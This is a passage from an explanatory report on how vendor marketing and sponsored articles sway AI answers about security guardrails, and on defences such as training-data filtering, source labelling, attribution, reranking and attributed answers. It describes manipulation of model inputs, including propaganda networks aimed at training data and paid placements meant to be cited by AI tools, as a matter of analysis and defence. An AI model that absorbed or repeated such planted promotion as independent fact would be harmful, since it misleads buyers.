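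Where a company publishes can matter more than how much it publishes. Liu and colleagues compared matching articles on platforms that AI tools often cite and on ones they rarely or never cite. The articles on the often-cited platforms always appeared in answers first. In the weakest case, 40 posts on a new website received no citations in a week. A small vendor's own blog may therefore have little effect on AI answers, while an article on a well-known site could have a large effect. This gives vendors a reason to buy sponsored articles there even if few people read them.

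### Who pays for the research

Much of the research on GEO comes from companies that sell it. The table lists the main studies, starting with those whose authors stand to gain the least from the results.

| Study | Authors' interest |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | University researchers who bought GEO services in order to study them |
| Chen and Chen | University researchers, but the paper also gives companies marketing advice |
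| Chen and Koudas | University researchers who run the monitoring platform that collected the answers, with questions written for organisations that use it |
| Overthink Group | Marketing agency that worked with a seller of AI monitoring, but describes its method in detail |
| Kumar | Works for a GEO company and uses its customers' data |
| Hard Numbers, via Compare the Cloud; DerivateX; GrackerAI; Temso; Yesilyurt | Marketing and GEO companies, or their staff, publicising their own findings |

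More independent studies aren't always better or more relevant. Overthink Group describes its prompts, which makes its study easier to repeat than some academic work. The most independent studies mostly concern Chinese platforms, which a bank in London or New York may never encounter through its AI tools.

It also helps to ask whether a result serves the interests of whoever published it. GrackerAI, a GEO company, benefits when brands fear that AI tools ignore them, so its announcement that 73% of security vendors got no citations from ChatGPT needs more checking than a result that would drive customers away. Chen and Koudas's finding that popular page features don't work is more credible by this test, since it undercuts advice that the industry sells. But they run a monitoring platform, so they stand to benefit from their recommendation that companies keep monitoring their citations.

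## Filtering, labelling and weighting text by its source

AI developers can remove or label a vendor's page before training. When a search returns the page, they can give it less weight or name the seller in the answer. The trials described here used state propaganda, invented biographies, health documents and general web text, not marketing for security products.

### Removing pages before training

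The closest precedent is TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. Its developers tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training text, first by dropping pages from blacklisted web addresses in every language (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). The blacklists included outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network. This group of pro-Russian sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach language models' training data rather than human readers.

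The team still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They sorted that text into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers. Training took about 1.5 million processor hours, too many for Bergmanis and colleagues to train a second version without the filter, and they did not test the model for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda and that the filter may have removed ordinary forum discussion.

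They deleted whole topics, including the war, because Russian law punishes dissent on them and most Russian pages therefore give one view. That reasoning doesn't apply to guardrails, whose critics are free to publish. Deleting every page about guardrails would remove *BELLS-O* along with the vendors' brochures. The part of the method that could carry over is the list of web addresses, which would contain vendors' sites.

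Such a list would miss text that vendors place on other people's sites. If the maker of the hypothetical guardrail wrote 30 of the 40 pages it appears on, and 20 of those 30 are on the maker's own site, the list would miss the other 10.

| Filter | Maker's pages left | Retellings left | Independent tests left | Share derived from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 8 | 2 | 95% |
| Maker's own site removed | 10 | 8 | 2 | 90% |
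| Everything the maker wrote removed | 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The filter halves the amount of text about the product but barely changes the balance. Halving the text would help if models learn a claim only after seeing it thousands of times, as the experiments on planted beliefs suggest. It would help much less if a model repeats whatever claims appear on most pages about a product.

The list would also remove vendors' least promotional text. It would drop AWS's user guide, vendors' notices about flaws in their own products and their threat research, but keep Allen's retelling of the 99% figure. A narrower rule could use a format classifier, like the one by Wettig and colleagues, to remove only product pages and press releases from the listed sites. This would keep most of the documentation, but also any marketing that the classifier mistakes for research.

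### Labelling pages during training

A developer who doesn't want to delete a page can label it with its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The model could use the name to predict the text but wasn't trained to predict the name. They left the names out for the last 10% of training, because a model trained only on pages with names did badly without them.

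A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The researchers then tried other labels.

| Label in front of each page | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Domain name replaced by a random string | 56.7 |
| Topic of two or three words, written by another model | 56.6 |
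| Ending of the domain name only, such as "org" | 56.2 |

The random strings worked as well as real names, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which pages share a source, rather than from the names themselves. A label would therefore group an obscure start-up's pages just as effectively as a famous company's. But a sponsored article would carry the publisher's domain name, and the model would learn to associate the article with the publisher's news.

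These scores don't show that the labels made the model harder to mislead. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but the ordinary model with more training data reached 37.8. The researchers also trained each model only once.

The labels did make the model easier to steer. Putting the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before the questions raised the model's score on a commonsense test from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. A developer could similarly add the address of an independent testing laboratory when a buyer asks about a guardrail. The model might then write more like a tester, but it would have no additional test results to draw on.

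A later study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), found that labelling text with its full web address sped up training, but that quality scores and broad labels for topic and format did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that those labels had been too coarse. A quality score with three levels made no difference, but one at least ten times finer let a model reach in 60 billion tokens the performance that normally took 100 billion. Adding the web address to the finer score brought no lasting further gain.

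A label with only two values, "vendor" and "independent", is probably too coarse to save any training time when placed before each page, so developers would have to add it for accuracy alone. It is slightly more promising after the page, where the model has to predict it from the text. Fan and colleagues found that even the three-level score saved about 20% of the training tokens in that position. A "paid for by the seller" label there would train the model to recognise advertising, if somebody had already identified enough advertisements correctly.

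### Whether models learn which sources to trust

Labels would be more useful if models learned in training which ones mark reliable text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with made-up aliases for famous people. Each training statement linking an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the rest of the training text about the alias, which might describe xyz as a queen, and statements with the second tag contradicted it.

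The researchers then trained the model on new statements under both tags, this time with no other text to check them against. The model later answered questions more accurately about the new aliases that had come with the reliable tag. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

This is encouraging for labelling in general but less so for marketing. In one variation, each tag had its usual reliability for only 95% of the aliases. The model then relied more on the tag than on whether a particular statement agreed with the rest of the text. In the same way, a model could trust the occasional sponsored article because it appears in a trade magazine that is usually right.

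The model's only evidence of reliability was also agreement with the rest of its training text. If 95% of the pages about a guardrail derive from its maker, the maker's claims agree with nearly all the training text about the product and would look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, famous names in the documents did not clearly strengthen the planted beliefs. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat, which suggests that a technical white paper might persuade a model more than a plain product page. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Krasheninnikov's team taught the model how reliable each tag was, using about 1,000 examples per tag, while Slocum's team only changed the names in the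 documents.

### Tracing an answer back to training text

A buyer could discount a claim more easily if the model named the page the claim came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a small model to cite its sources. They wrote 100,000 documents of facts about fictitious people, gave each document an identifier, and continued the model's pretraining on them. They then used half of the documents to train the model to answer questions and cite the identifier, and tested it on the other half.

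Placing the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, mostly failed. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better, and the model's first choice of document was then right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. But the repetition added about 80% more tokens to the training text. An alternative that avoided this repetition was to place the identifier once and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing it, which makes each answer longer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025), a later study of the same problem, reports a method that adds 1.47 billion tokens of generated text to link facts with their sources.

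Each fact in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues appeared in only one original document. AWS's 99% figure appears on many sites, so a model citing one of them might name a site that repeats AWS's claim, making the figure seem to come from an independent source. To save money, the researchers suggest limiting the method to sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would exclude vendor pages, which buyers have the most reason to want cited.

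Naming a broad group of sources is easier. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that tags each answer with the training dataset behind it, and the tag was right 95.9% of the time on average. A small classifier that read the finished answers did slightly better, at 98.0%. The five datasets covered very different subjects, including medical conversations and invented authors, so telling them apart was easier than telling a brochure for a guardrail from a review of it.

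Researchers can also search the training text after the model has answered. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps those with the rarest wording, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the text in advance. For most web pages, the user can see the original address.

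If OLMo repeated a vendor's slogan, a buyer could find the vendor's page this way, which is impossible with most commercial chatbots. Figures are harder to trace, because a phrase like "99% accuracy" probably appears on thousands of pages about unrelated products. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or that it supports it.

Reworded text is harder to trace with OLMoTrace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in computer code and using OLMoTrace to search for the originals. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method, because each new name broke up the matching passage. A press release reworded by a model would be hard to trace for the same reason. Methods that search by meaning can find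 reworded text, but they may return a page that only covers the same topic. *DataDignity* (2026) introduces a test for that mistake, with 3,537 invented articles and deliberately misleading look-alikes.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data by whether they lead to better training decisions than other methods given the same resources. For marketing, this would mean removing the pages that a method identifies as the source of an inflated claim, retraining the model, and checking whether it makes the claim less often.

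### Rules for search results and paid articles

Retrieval can undo a training filter, because a search can return a page that the developer removed. The search results depend partly on the search company's rules. In 2024 Google introduced a policy against publishing third-party content on a trusted website to exploit that site's ranking. Google clarified in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that the policy applies even if the host site is involved in producing the content. Google also says that moving the offending pages to another established site can break the policy.

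A sponsored article that a vendor places on a well-known site to get into AI answers comes close to what the policy forbids. But according to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce, Google's guidelines exempt press-release sites and sponsored content that a site publishes to earn money rather than to influence rankings. Whether such an article is acceptable could therefore depend on its purpose, which is hard to prove. The policy also covers only third-party content, so it doesn't apply to a vendor's list of the ten best guardrails on its own website.

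Google also treats paying for links, or for posts that contain links, as spam when the aim is to improve rankings. This rule made sense when links were the main benefit to advertisers. An article that repeats a brand's name and detection rate without a link would not match these examples, but an AI tool could still quote it.

After discussions with the European Commission, Google announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (28 August 2026) that it would enforce its policy on third-party content differently in the European Economic Area. It added that an overly broad application of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its search results. A bank in Frankfurt might therefore see more or fewer placed articles than a bank in New York, depending on how Google applies the new criteria.

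Disclosure law targets vendors and publishers. The FTC's labelling guidance and its order against accessiBe are US examples. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, but it protects consumers, and most buyers of guardrails are businesses.

Even a properly labelled article may reach a model without its label. Bergmanis and colleagues deleted lines that recur exactly from their training text, including advertising text and standard page headers and footers. A line such as "Sponsored content" recurs on every paid article a site publishes, so this step could remove the disclosure and keep the article. A crawler could easily prevent this by checking for standard disclosure phrases before the cleaning step and storing the result with the page's address, where it would be available for labelling training text and for search tools.

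### Weighting sources when the model answers

Once a search has returned its pages, the system can favour some types of source over others. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple formula:

score = match between page and question × weight for the type of source

On a collection of 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The system could read each document's source type from its accompanying data, and the method depends on this, according to the paper. The example below uses invented numbers to show why this matters for a sponsored article.

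| Page | Match | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's product page | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Independent test | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Sponsored article on a news site | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The weights move the independent test above the product page, but the sponsored article gets the news site's weight and ranks first. If every AI search tool used such weights, vendors would have a stronger reason to move their marketing from their own sites to other people's, where it is harder to recognise.

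The system can instead show the model where each page came from and let it decide how much to trust the page. *The SMeL Test* (2025) checks whether models ignore or overrule untrustworthy sources when each document comes with its web address, and the models tested did poorly. Asking a model to rate its sources first may not help much either. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), doing so raised one model's TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19, though TruthfulQA hardly measures how a model handles a seller's claims.

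Stating a source's reliability as a number doesn't solve the problem. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, after reading that a predictor with a given accuracy had picked one of them. Both models moved towards the predictor's choice even when its accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, or 0%, which means the choice is wrong. They moved further towards a predictor with 1% accuracy than towards one with 5%. A label such as "this vendor's claims are usually exaggerated" might therefore leave the vendor's figure with too much influence, just because the figure is there. Telling models to be sceptical had similarly uneven results in earlier experiments.

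A single weight per source is also too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a source's credibility depends on the claim, which overall ratings miss. AWS is the best source for the price of its checker and the languages it supports, but a much weaker one on whether the checker beats a rival's product. Giving AWS's pages a low weight for every question would make some answers worse.

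### Rewriting a slanted answer

A model can also report who is speaking and leave the discounting to the buyer. Suppose a university asks about ExampleDetect, an invented detector of AI-written text. A slanted answer might read:

> ExampleDetect identifies AI-written text with 98% accuracy, which makes it a reliable choice for universities.

A better answer would say who measured the figure, on what data, and whether anyone independent had repeated the test:

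> ExampleDetect's maker advertises 98% accuracy, which it measured itself on 2,000 news articles, half of them written by one AI model. I found no independent repeat of that test. A university team with no stated ties to the company tested the same version on 1,000 student essays, half of them AI-written, and measured 81% accuracy. The detector caught 70% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 8% of the students' own.

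Both answers use the 98% figure, which may be true. The second also shows that the figure comes from the seller and is based on news articles, while the university wants to check essays. Its last sentence is the most useful for a decision. If 100 of every 1,000 essays are AI-written, the detector will flag 70 of those and 72 honest ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

Ordinary citations don't guarantee that readers will know a claim comes from the vendor. *GenProve* (2026) describes training a model to attach the supporting source sentences to each sentence of its answer. Such a model could correctly link "98% accuracy" to the vendor's product page and still state it as a fact. A buyer who didn't open the link wouldn't know who measured the accuracy, so the sentence itself has to name the vendor.

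The model can only report what it finds. An honest answer to the bank could attribute the "up to 99%" figure to AWS but couldn't name the test behind it. It could also mention the low recall that Amazon's researchers published for the strictest setting. "I found no independent repeat" is a weaker claim than "there is none", because the search may have missed one.

Attribution also makes slant harder to measure. An auditor who records the first percentage in the better answer would record 98%, which gives the vendor's figure a weight of 1 even though the answer doesn't endorse it. Auditors would need to record separately which figures an answer mentions and which one it advises the buyer to rely on.

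### Deciding which sources have an interest

All of these methods need someone to decide which sources have a conflict of interest, and everyone who could do it has interests of their own. Academics benefit from publishing striking results. The FTC overstated how badly Workado's detector performed when it announced its case against the company. AI companies have the most direct conflict, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell guardrails as well as models. If one of them filtered out "vendor" pages before training its model, it would be choosing what the model learns about its competitors.

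EU institutions and national regulators had already restricted many of the sites on Tilde's blacklists, and Bergmanis and colleagues stress that complying was a legal duty rather than an editorial choice. They chose the topic filter themselves. No regulator keeps a list of companies whose marketing should be kept out of training data, and a government that started one would gain considerable power over what models output about businesses.

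Giving vendors' text a low weight would also favour established products. A new guardrail with no independent tests would drop down the results however good it was, while an older rival with many reviews stayed at the top. Buyers relying on a system that ignored vendors would also have been slow to learn that specialised guardrails had caught up with general models at content moderation.

Models often favour repeated claims, so a system without any rule about sources gives more influence to whoever publishes most, which for a new security product is usually the seller.

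Much of the difficulty in labelling sources comes from trying to label trustworthiness, because whether a source is biased is a matter of opinion. Whether it sells the product, sells a competing one or was paid for the article is a matter of fact, though sometimes a hidden one. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that reliability ratings should not decide verdicts, partly because people can dispute the judgments behind them.

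A factual label has to describe the relation between a page and a product rather than the whole website, because AWS is the seller when it writes about Automated Reasoning checks but a competitor when it writes about Lakera Guard. Similar labels could cover other interested parties. The label on an academic benchmark would list its funders and any ties to the products it tests, and a model's recommendation of a guardrail made by its own developer would have to include that fact.
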